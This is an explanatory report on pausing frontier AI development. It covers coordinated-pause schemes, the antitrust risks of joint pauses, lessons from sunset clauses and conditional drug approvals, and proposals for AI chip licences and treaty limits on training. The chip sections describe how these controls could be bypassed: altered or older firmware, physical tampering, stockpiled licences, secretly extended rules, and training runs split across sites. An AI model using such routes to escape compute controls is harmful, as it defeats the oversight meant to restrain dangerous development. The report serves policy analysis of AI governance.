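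Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told Outlook Business that Anthropic was promoting an option it did not plan to take, with its stock market flotation in mind. An offer to pause under conditions that nobody can yet meet requires little of Anthropic now. The wording "We expect that we would" is also a forecast, which the company can revise without breaking its word. But Anthropic promised to help build the means of verification, which might include the chip monitoring that some treaty proposals rely on. Its spending on that work would be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

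### Coordinated pausing

A more detailed plan already existed. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that a failed safety test at one company should stop similar work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
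3. The developer, or a third party such as an auditor, notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the model against theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The third step changes the incentives most. A company that reports a dangerous result under its own policy may lose ground to competitors, so it has a reason to interpret the result generously. If its competitors must stop as well, it loses much less by reporting honestly. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, it slowed its own work. Under this scheme, Google and Anthropic would also have had to pause work on similar models.

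The scheme also makes a false trigger more harmful, because one mistaken test can stop several companies. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold, but recognise that it must not let dangerous models through. They do not specify the threshold or how similar a model must be before its developer has to pause. A competitor told to stop would have a strong incentive to argue that its model was different.

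The four versions of the scheme differ in how firmly they bind developers. Felstead (2026), an antitrust researcher, finds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the more firmly a voluntary scheme binds developers to one another, the greater the legal risk.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Risk under American antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides for itself |
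| Joint agreement | Promises to one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Lower than for a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| Legal duty | A statute | Low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

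Courts might reject safety as a defence even under the more lenient test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more willing to accept a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from states that need not follow federal policy.

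Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause credible, but they also create the legal risk because they help to prove that an agreement exists. A company that stops alone faces the least legal interference, but it gets 0 in the table.

Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, though he considers this the least likely remedy in the near term. A more modest option is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain in new guidelines when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason. The two agencies had already opened an inquiry into collaborations between competitors. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could become a cover for ordinary collusion.

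Other antitrust specialists mostly agree with him about the exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an informal poll of experts that the business lobby published in November, found almost no support for one but considerable support for official guidance. One respondent suggested that the agencies could promptly answer companies' requests for advance opinions, and warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

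A pause law would avoid the legal risk and the opportunity for collusion, and it could include the penalties that a voluntary agreement lacks. Guidance is quicker and easier to revise, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the courts.

### September 2026 and after

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that morning. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed work.

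They endorsed pacing, not a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and does not mean stopping training or technical progress. His plan has three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own by promising to let evaluators work inside the company. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support.

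Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements and press reports and contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Competitors usually need to hear one another's promises before they can rely on them, but the plaintiffs are using these public promises as evidence.

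David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, and others in Silicon Valley also objected that a slowdown would let China catch up. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would regard their statements as a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. The dare is a reasonable test of sincerity, but the companies would have to stop without any assurance that their rivals would too, which is when stopping would hurt them most.

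Amodei accepts much of the argument about China. He wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, and that slowing down more would endanger national security. If the lead were eight months, they could give up at most eight months in total. The argument therefore limits how long American companies can slow down, but it does not rule out a short slowdown. It also makes the length depend on an estimate of the lead, which companies would have a reason to get wrong. A company that wanted to resume could conclude that China was closer than it had thought, much as Moscow could point to France.

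By early December the companies had announced no joint limit on training. The only restrictions they had made public since the endorsements were ones each company had adopted separately, including OpenAI's second training pause in late September and Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait. Acting separately carries little antitrust risk, but none of these measures required a competitor to do anything in return.

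## Sunset clauses in law and drug approval

A sunset clause ends a law, licence or permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. A company that pauses voluntarily has to decide to stop while its rivals carry on, but that decision is unnecessary if its permission to do dangerous work expires by default.

### How expiry reverses the default

Suppose 55 of the 100 US senators want a hazardous activity to continue and 45 want it to stop. Most bills need 60 votes. If the law permitting the activity is permanent, the 45 cannot repeal it and the activity continues. If the law expires, the 55 cannot renew it and the activity stops. Whenever each side has between 41 and 59 votes, neither can pass a bill, so the outcome depends on whether the law expires.

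In 1789, Thomas Jefferson proposed in a letter to James Madison that every law should lapse after 19 years, which he reckoned was about the length of a generation. He expected the objection that people could simply repeal the laws they disliked, and answered that repeal is not equivalent to automatic expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct any new proposal.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the modern case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A temporary law is easier to pass because opponents know they will get another chance to defeat it, but harder to keep because its supporters have to win again. Legislators also know more by the second vote. Gersen thought this added knowledge especially valuable when a risk is newly recognised, and he favoured a presumption that laws responding to such risks should be temporary. But those laws are often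 restrictions, and the risky activity can resume when they expire.

### Permissions and restrictions

| What expires | If nobody acts | Who must win a fresh decision | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission | The activity stops | Those who want to continue | American surveillance powers, some new drugs in the EU |
| A restriction | The activity may resume | Those who want the limit | The US assault weapons ban, New START |

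The US assault weapons ban of 1994 prohibited the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. It passed the House of Representatives by two votes, after its sponsors accepted a ten-year limit to win support. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to extend it for another ten years, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension. But the Senate had attached the extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, and it then rejected the whole bill. House leaders never held a vote on an extension, and the ban ended that September.

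The deadline also came before there was enough evidence to judge the ban. The law had exempted weapons and magazines that people already owned, and millions of the larger magazines were still in circulation. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, thought it was too early to judge its effect on gun violence and expected any effect to be small.

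New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, also had an expiry date, as did many of the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. New START capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two governments used the only extension it allowed, which was five years. To keep the limits after the extension ended, they needed a new agreement.

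Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that President Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. António Guterres (2026), the United Nations Secretary-General, pointed out that the expiry left Russia and the United States without binding limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time in more than half a century.

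The number of weapons did not rise at once. Russia's foreign minister said that his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, a conditional promise much like those of the nuclear test moratorium. In November, *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) found that the United States, Russia and China each still had fewer than 700 launchers and proposed that each pledge to stay below that number. Countries can count missiles and bombers by satellite, so the pledge would need no inspections, but it would not limit warheads. The three countries' leaders had met in Shenzhen two days earlier and promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks.

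A halt meant to last until a danger has passed should therefore not end on a fixed date, which is a weakness of Anthropic's 14-day wait. The end of the 1974 deferral of recombinant DNA experiments depended instead on what scientists learned about the hazards and how to contain them.

### How often reviews end anything

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977. Another 34 states have since adopted some version, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission, which runs the Texas reviews. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws.

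Most Texas agencies have an expiry date, typically 12 years after their last renewal. Before that date, the commission's staff spend three to eight months reviewing the agency, starting with whether the state still needs it. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then recommends whether to keep the agency. If the legislature doesn't pass a bill to continue it, the agency has a year to wind up its work.

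The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. They led the legislature to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of the number of reviews) and to abolish another 54 (9%) while transferring or consolidating their functions. The 9% figure overstates how much activity ended. In 2025, for example, the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire but moved the lottery to another department. The reviews also include some bodies, such as river authorities, that the process cannot abolish, so both percentages understate how often it abolishes the bodies it can.

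A low rate of termination can add up over repeated reviews. If a permission has a 95% chance of renewal at each review, and the reviews are independent, its chance of surviving ten of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That chance falls to just under half if the renewal rate is 93%, the share of Texas reviews that did not end in outright abolition. Ten reviews take 120 years on a 12-year cycle, but only ten years with annual renewal.

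In practice reviews are not independent, because a body that survives one is more likely to survive the next. Suppose half of all permissions are certain to be renewed and the other half have a 90% chance at each review. The average chance of renewal at the first review is still 95%, but 67% of the permissions will survive ten reviews. That is reassuring if the permissions certain to be renewed are the useful ones, but if they merely have powerful supporters, the reviews remove the wrong permissions.

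Reviews change agencies more often than they end them. The Texas legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. In the two sessions before 2025, the process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, including those for guard dog trainers. A review that only adds conditions to a dangerous activity may still be worthwhile, but it does not stop the activity as promised.

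### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed intelligence agencies to obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The main objection each time was that the agencies also collected Americans' messages with these foreigners, and that the FBI could search for those messages without a warrant.

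The renewals did produce reforms. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 law. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The renewal explains only part of that drop, because the FBI had begun tightening its own procedures before Congress wrote them into law.

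The 2024 law set the next deadline for 20 April 2026. Congress postponed it by ten days and then, on 30 April, by about six weeks, with the House voting 261–111 for the second extension (The Washington Times, 2026). By early June a three-year renewal with modest reforms looked possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the power while Pulte was Trump's choice (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026), and it expired on 12 June. It had lapsed only once before, briefly in 2024, when the Senate narrowly missed a midnight deadline, according to Newsday.

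Surveillance continued anyway. A special court approves the government's procedures each year for up to 12 months, and had last done so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition rule keeps existing court orders, and the instructions to companies based on them, in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need to show a court probable cause for each target, and it had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

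The sunset clause ended a power that Congress had renewed three times. But the immediate cause was a quarrel over an appointment, which had little to do with whether the country still needed the surveillance. A transition rule also made it easier to let the law expire, because lawmakers knew that very little would stop for nine months.

The power's supporters hope to restore it before those nine months end. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to pass a renewal before a new Democratic majority takes over, by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Congress had not restored the power by early December.

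### How sunsets fail

Sunset clauses most often fail through routine renewal. An American president's declaration of a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and he and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. The president who holds the emergency powers also decides whether to keep them, and needs only to sign a renewal to do so.

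Congress sometimes disregards expiry dates. The Congressional Budget Office found that lawmakers had provided more than $500 billion for 2024 to activities whose legal authorisation had expired. Those dates had little force because Congress could keep funding the activities without renewing their authorisation.

When expiry would cause real disruption, legislators often extend the deadline at the last minute. An official at the American Civil Liberties Union told News From The States that some members of Congress exaggerated the danger of a lapse in Section 702 to force colleagues to accept a long renewal. Legislators can also use the threat of expiry to pursue unrelated aims. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without continuing the board that licenses the state's doctors. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, had used the deadline to press for a special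 session on other bills, including one restricting transgender people's use of public toilets. The governor called the session, and lawmakers continued the board but did not pass the toilet bill.

Dependence makes the threat more convincing. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. Analysts have organised their work around the surveillance since 2008, so ending it now would be more disruptive than never having started it. A developer with a renewable permission has a reason to create similar dependence before the first review, for instance by signing long contracts with hospitals or the armed forces.

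Each renewal also invites lobbying. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued that expiring tax breaks let legislators repeatedly collect contributions from the same beneficiaries. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. In Texas, proposals to deregulate or transfer some health-related licensing programmes drew about 2,500 public comments during the 2014–2015 reviews, according to the Texas Comptroller. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups use must-pass bills to enlarge government. People who benefit from a permission will attend every review, but those it might harm may not know they are affected.

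Some of these problems have partial remedies. A law can stagger expiry dates so that no single expiry threatens a whole service, and it can allow a year for winding up, as Texas does. It can also require a separate vote on each renewal, though a later legislature can usually repeal that requirement. Removing the threat of abolition is simpler but gives up the main advantage of a sunset clause. A bill in the Texas Legislature provided for a review of one investigative office but specified that the office would survive even if lawmakers did not explicitly continue it.

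### Drugs approved on early evidence

Drug regulators sometimes allow a drug to be sold before the evidence is complete, which is probably the closest existing parallel to permitting hazardous development. The drug may turn out to be useless or harmful. The company holds most of the data and earns money as long as sales continue, but an outside body can halt sales.

The European Union has granted conditional authorisations since 2006 for drugs that address an unmet medical need. The company must show that the benefits appear to outweigh the risks and that it can supply fuller evidence later. The authorisation lasts one year. To renew it, the company must apply at least six months before it expires and report on the studies it still has to complete. Once those studies confirm the benefit, regulators can convert the authorisation into an ordinary one.

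Under accelerated approval, which the United States introduced in 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug because it improves a measure likely to predict benefit, such as tumour size. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients do better. The approval has no expiry date, so if the trial fails or never finishes, the drug stays on sale until the company withdraws it or the FDA completes a withdrawal procedure.

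| | EU conditional authorisation | US accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One year, renewable | Indefinite |
| If nobody acts | The authorisation lapses | Sales continue |
| Approvals counted | 30, from 2006 to 2016 | 278, from 1992 to about 2022 |
| Converted to ordinary approval | 11 | About half |
| Withdrawn | 2, both by companies for commercial reasons | About one in eight |
| Still awaiting confirmation | 17 | 104 |

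The European figures come from the European Medicines Agency's 2017 report on the first ten years of conditional authorisation, and the American ones from a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general. Of the 104 American drug applications with unfinished trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and one trial was almost 12 years late. The two sets of figures cover different drugs and periods, so they cannot show which system works better. However, the EU revoked no conditional authorisations in those ten years, which shows that annual expiry does not guarantee strictness.

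Later American figures for cancer drugs look better. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 46 uses to which the FDA had given early approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had since converted 63% to ordinary approval, 22% had been withdrawn, and 15% were still waiting after more than six years. Yet confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43%. The FDA had converted some of the others based on measures like those behind the early approval, so a conversion is weaker proof of benefit than it sounds.

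Two contested withdrawals show how much difference an expiry date makes. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it did not work, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The company contested this, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. European regulators authorised Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2014 and kept renewing it although the evidence remained inconclusive. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. The company asked for a re-examination, patients' families campaigned for the drug, and the European Commission sent the recommendation back for further work. The authorisation ended in March 2025.

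The European process took 18 months from the first negative recommendation, and the American one took 30. The burden of proof favoured the European regulators throughout, but EU rules keep an authorisation in force while officials consider a timely renewal application, so delay helps the company there too. A stricter rule would let the authorisation lapse on its expiry date and allow a later decision to revive it, but patients doing well on a drug would then lose it because of paperwork.

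Regulators find it hard to take away a drug that patients rely on. In 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw midodrine, which it had approved in 1996 for people who faint on standing up, because companies had never confirmed its benefit. Patients and doctors protested, and within weeks the agency let sales continue. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, makes companies report progress every 180 days and simplifies withdrawal.

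### Proving the threat afresh

Renewal reviews usually assess whether an activity is effective and safe. A developer that justified dangerous work by citing a threat should also have to show, at every renewal, that the threat still exists.

The US Food and Drug Administration can allow emergency use of unapproved medical products after the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it. These declarations originally lapsed after a year unless the secretary renewed them, but Congress removed that limit in 2013. When the public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023, the emergency authorisations continued because they rested on a separate declaration with no expiry date.

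A stronger clause would name the threat when the work begins, set a date for each renewal and give the decision to someone who does not gain from continuing. If the applicant could not show that the threat remained, the permission would end, except for work needed to shut down safely. A developer with a new reason to continue would have to submit a new application rather than substitute that reason for the old one.

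Suppose the Manhattan Project's permission to work at Los Alamos had expired every six months from January 1944, and renewal had required evidence of a German bomb programme. The January 1945 application would have come soon after Allied investigators concluded that Germany had no bomb. The project's leaders could still have argued, perhaps successfully, that a bomb would shorten the war with Japan. But they would have had to argue this openly to whoever judged the application, and scientists who had joined because of Germany could have learned that the project's purpose had changed.

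Such a clause rewards developers for exaggerating. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. At a renewal hearing, the judge would need intelligence from someone other than the applicant, and could compare the applicant's earlier predictions with what had happened since.

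When renewals are more frequent, reviewers notice sooner that a threat has vanished, but they also halt justified work by mistake more often. Suppose they recognise a real threat 90% of the time and mistake a vanished threat for a real one 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, work that has lost its justification has a 9% chance (0.3²) of passing two more reviews. But if the threat is real, the chance of at least one mistaken halt is 19% over two reviews and 65% over ten. A right to reapply quickly with new evidence would make those mistakes less harmful.

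The hardest case for a sunset clause is a race in which two AI developers each justify their work by the danger that the other will succeed first. Both can truthfully show at every renewal that the threat exists, because each is the other's threat, so the clause would never stop either of them. To prevent this, renewal would have to depend on whether the rival would continue even if the applicant stopped, and both permissions would have to come up for renewal on the same day. An applicant that had refused a verifiable joint halt could then no longer cite its rival's work as a reason to continue.

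## AI permissions that lapse unless renewed

When a legal permission expires, someone still has to make the holder stop. A developer whose licence had expired could keep its computers running while it appealed, just as American surveillance has continued since Section 702 expired. Several researchers have therefore proposed building the expiry into the chips that train AI models. The chips would work only with a current licence, so a halt would begin once the issuer stopped renewing licences and the existing ones ran out.

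### How a chip licence works

The simplest design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It is called offline licensing, because the chip does not need an internet connection. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The process has five steps:

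1. The chip's owner applies to a regulator, by email if necessary, and the regulator decides whether to approve.
2. The regulator signs the licence with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds.
3. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
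4. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number and works normally while a meter counts down the allowance.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no further computing.

The signature prevents forgery, the identity number stops an owner from copying one licence to many chips, and the serial number prevents reuse. All three checks depend on the firmware, so an owner who could install an altered or older version would bypass them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already rejects firmware that is too old or lacks the proper signature. Petrie does not say which body should issue licences but advises against letting chipmakers do it, because they might approve too many to avoid bad publicity.

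The regulator cannot recall a licence, so a halt takes effect only as licences run out, and an owner could prepare for a halt by stockpiling them. Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones. Existing hardware may also require long licences. The most secure way to record a used licence is to burn out a microscopic fuse, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days.

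Firmware alone would not stop an attacker who can physically alter the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each controlling an essential operation. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero, generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the operations they control. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

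Both designs stop all the work a chip does, whether it is training a new model or running an old one for a hospital. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to be more selective. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes adding a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure. The processor would monitor the AI chip and could, for example, block training above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes making the rules themselves expire, perhaps every three months. If nobody approved new rules or extended the old ones, the chips would lock.

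### What exists in late 2026

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still classed remote shutdown and built-in off-switches among technologies without working prototypes. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By that estimate, if development began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

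American legislation covers where chips are rather than whether their permission has expired. The text of the Chip Security Act that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the government a year to require that exported chips have a mechanism to check for illegal diversion. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits of the buyer's premises would satisfy the version that a House committee passed in March.

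A congressman quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) says Nvidia has privately accepted that chip tracking is feasible. Its industry association had called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed it. Tracking would make a licensing scheme easier to run, because a regulator could refuse to renew licences for missing chips.

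### Keys held by several states

A single regulator could halt its own country's developers, but other countries could not be sure that it would. Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing. In the strictest version, every bloc holds a key, and a licence needs signatures from all of them. If one bloc breaks an agreement, any other can refuse to sign, and the offender's chips stop when their licences run out. Aarne and Petrie expect countries that are falling behind to use the veto as leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, rather than to exercise it regularly.

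Their model of whether an AI agreement would last gives each side a value of 1 for keeping it and V for winning a race. If one side breaks the agreement, the race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke it first wins with probability w. Losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, so keeping the agreement is better if

V(1 − d)w < 1.

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74 when winning is worth 1.5, or below 0.56 when winning is worth 2. Mutual keys should reduce w, since a state that cheats can lose the use of its chips. But Aarne and Petrie also describe a case in which the keys would increase w, because a state that had secretly found a way around its own locks could refuse to sign for everybody else and have the only working chips.

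A key-holder can also use the threat of a halt to demand something unrelated to AI, and a state with little AI industry of its own has the least to lose from making that threat. A key-holder may instead withhold its signature by mistake, perhaps because of false intelligence or a lost key. If each of five key-holders has a 2% chance a year of wrongly withholding, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless halt is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6% a year. Over five years it is about 40%.

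Requiring fewer signatures to renew a permission makes needless halts rarer, but it also makes justified halts harder to achieve. The table assumes each state would withhold its signature 60% of the time if the danger were real.

| Signatures needed | States that must withhold to cause a halt | Chance of a needless halt in a year | Chance of a halt if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 9.6% | 99% |
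| Four | 2 | 0.4% | 91% |
| Three | 3 | 0.008% | 68% |
| Any one | 5 | Almost zero | 8% |

On these figures, requiring four signatures looks best, because it prevents most needless halts and gives up little protection. But real states would be less independent than these figures imply. Allies might act on the same false report, and two states could together extort concessions from the other three. The United States and China would each probably insist on a veto.

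As a compromise, Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every key-holder to approve new rules but only some of them, such as a majority, to extend the current ones. One state could then block a change but could not stop everyone's chips by refusing an extension. This creates a different way to cheat, because a group large enough to approve an extension could secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres after all the states had agreed to stricter ones.

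### Bans that stay until somebody lifts them

Other proposals would forbid dangerous training by treaty. The most detailed is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations already used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025.

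Inspectors would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). People could keep using existing models, but the ban might last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

The treaty's ban continues if nobody acts, just as an unlicensed chip stays locked, but under the treaty the chips still work. A government that abandoned the treaty could start a large training run the same day, whereas under mutual keys it would first have to defeat the locks or make new chips without them. The treaty therefore offers less protection against a government that cheats. It also does less harm if the alarm is false, because a deadlocked treaty council would not switch off a hospital's AI system.

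MIRI's draft would rely on inspectors at first and eventually use controls built into chips. Scher (2025) explained in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that current chips are not secure enough against tampering by the governments that own them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines a limit on training with offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button". An authority could renew licences automatically in normal times and refuse in an emergency. Automatic renewal would be convenient for chip owners, but it gives up much of the benefit of expiry, because work continues until somebody decides to stop it. Officials would have to make that decision under pressure from everyone who depends on the chips.

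### What would end a halt

A halt with no agreed end may be hard to start. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies how to tell that its purpose has been achieved. They mostly explain how a country can leave early. Governments may change their views of risks and benefits faster for AI than in other fields, so they will be reluctant to sign an agreement they cannot leave. If they do sign, they may be more likely to break it.

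Finke quotes conditions that MIRI has suggested for lifting its ban, including a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Finke thinks countries could easily verify that such a project exists, but would find it harder to tell whether safety research has made enough progress. A panel of experts could decide whether the alignment methods work, but governments might not accept its judgment, especially if they worried more about unemployment or military rivals than about losing control of AI. A simpler test might require several years without a serious AI accident, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an accident, and a good record with restricted models is weak evidence about more powerful ones.

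Finke recommends that countries limit training for five years and settle the conditions for raising the limit later. They would set up an organisation to propose those conditions, which the countries themselves would have to approve. If they could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The notice is meant to let the others stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that has started building.

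This plan is easier to sign than a ban without an end date, but it has the same weakness as New START. The limit lapses if the countries fail to agree, so a country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories might be enough, which would reduce the problem if the obstructing country were not in the group.

The plan also assumes that countries do not hold keys to one another's chips. If they did, a right to withdraw would mean little unless the others had to release the departing country's chips. But a guaranteed release would remove much of the protection the keys were supposed to provide.

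### Better algorithms, older chips and the power of the issuer

A fixed limit on training becomes weaker as methods improve. If the computing needed to produce a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit regularly. MIRI's draft would also ban research into better training methods, but Scher called checking compliance with that ban one of the plan's weak points. A licence that shuts off a chip completely if it isn't renewed does not have this problem, but the shutdown would be so disruptive that governments would probably withhold renewal only in an emergency.

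Developers might also evade a limit by splitting a large training run across many sites. Ansari reports that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but a rule that depends on finding large clusters will miss more training runs as the technique improves.

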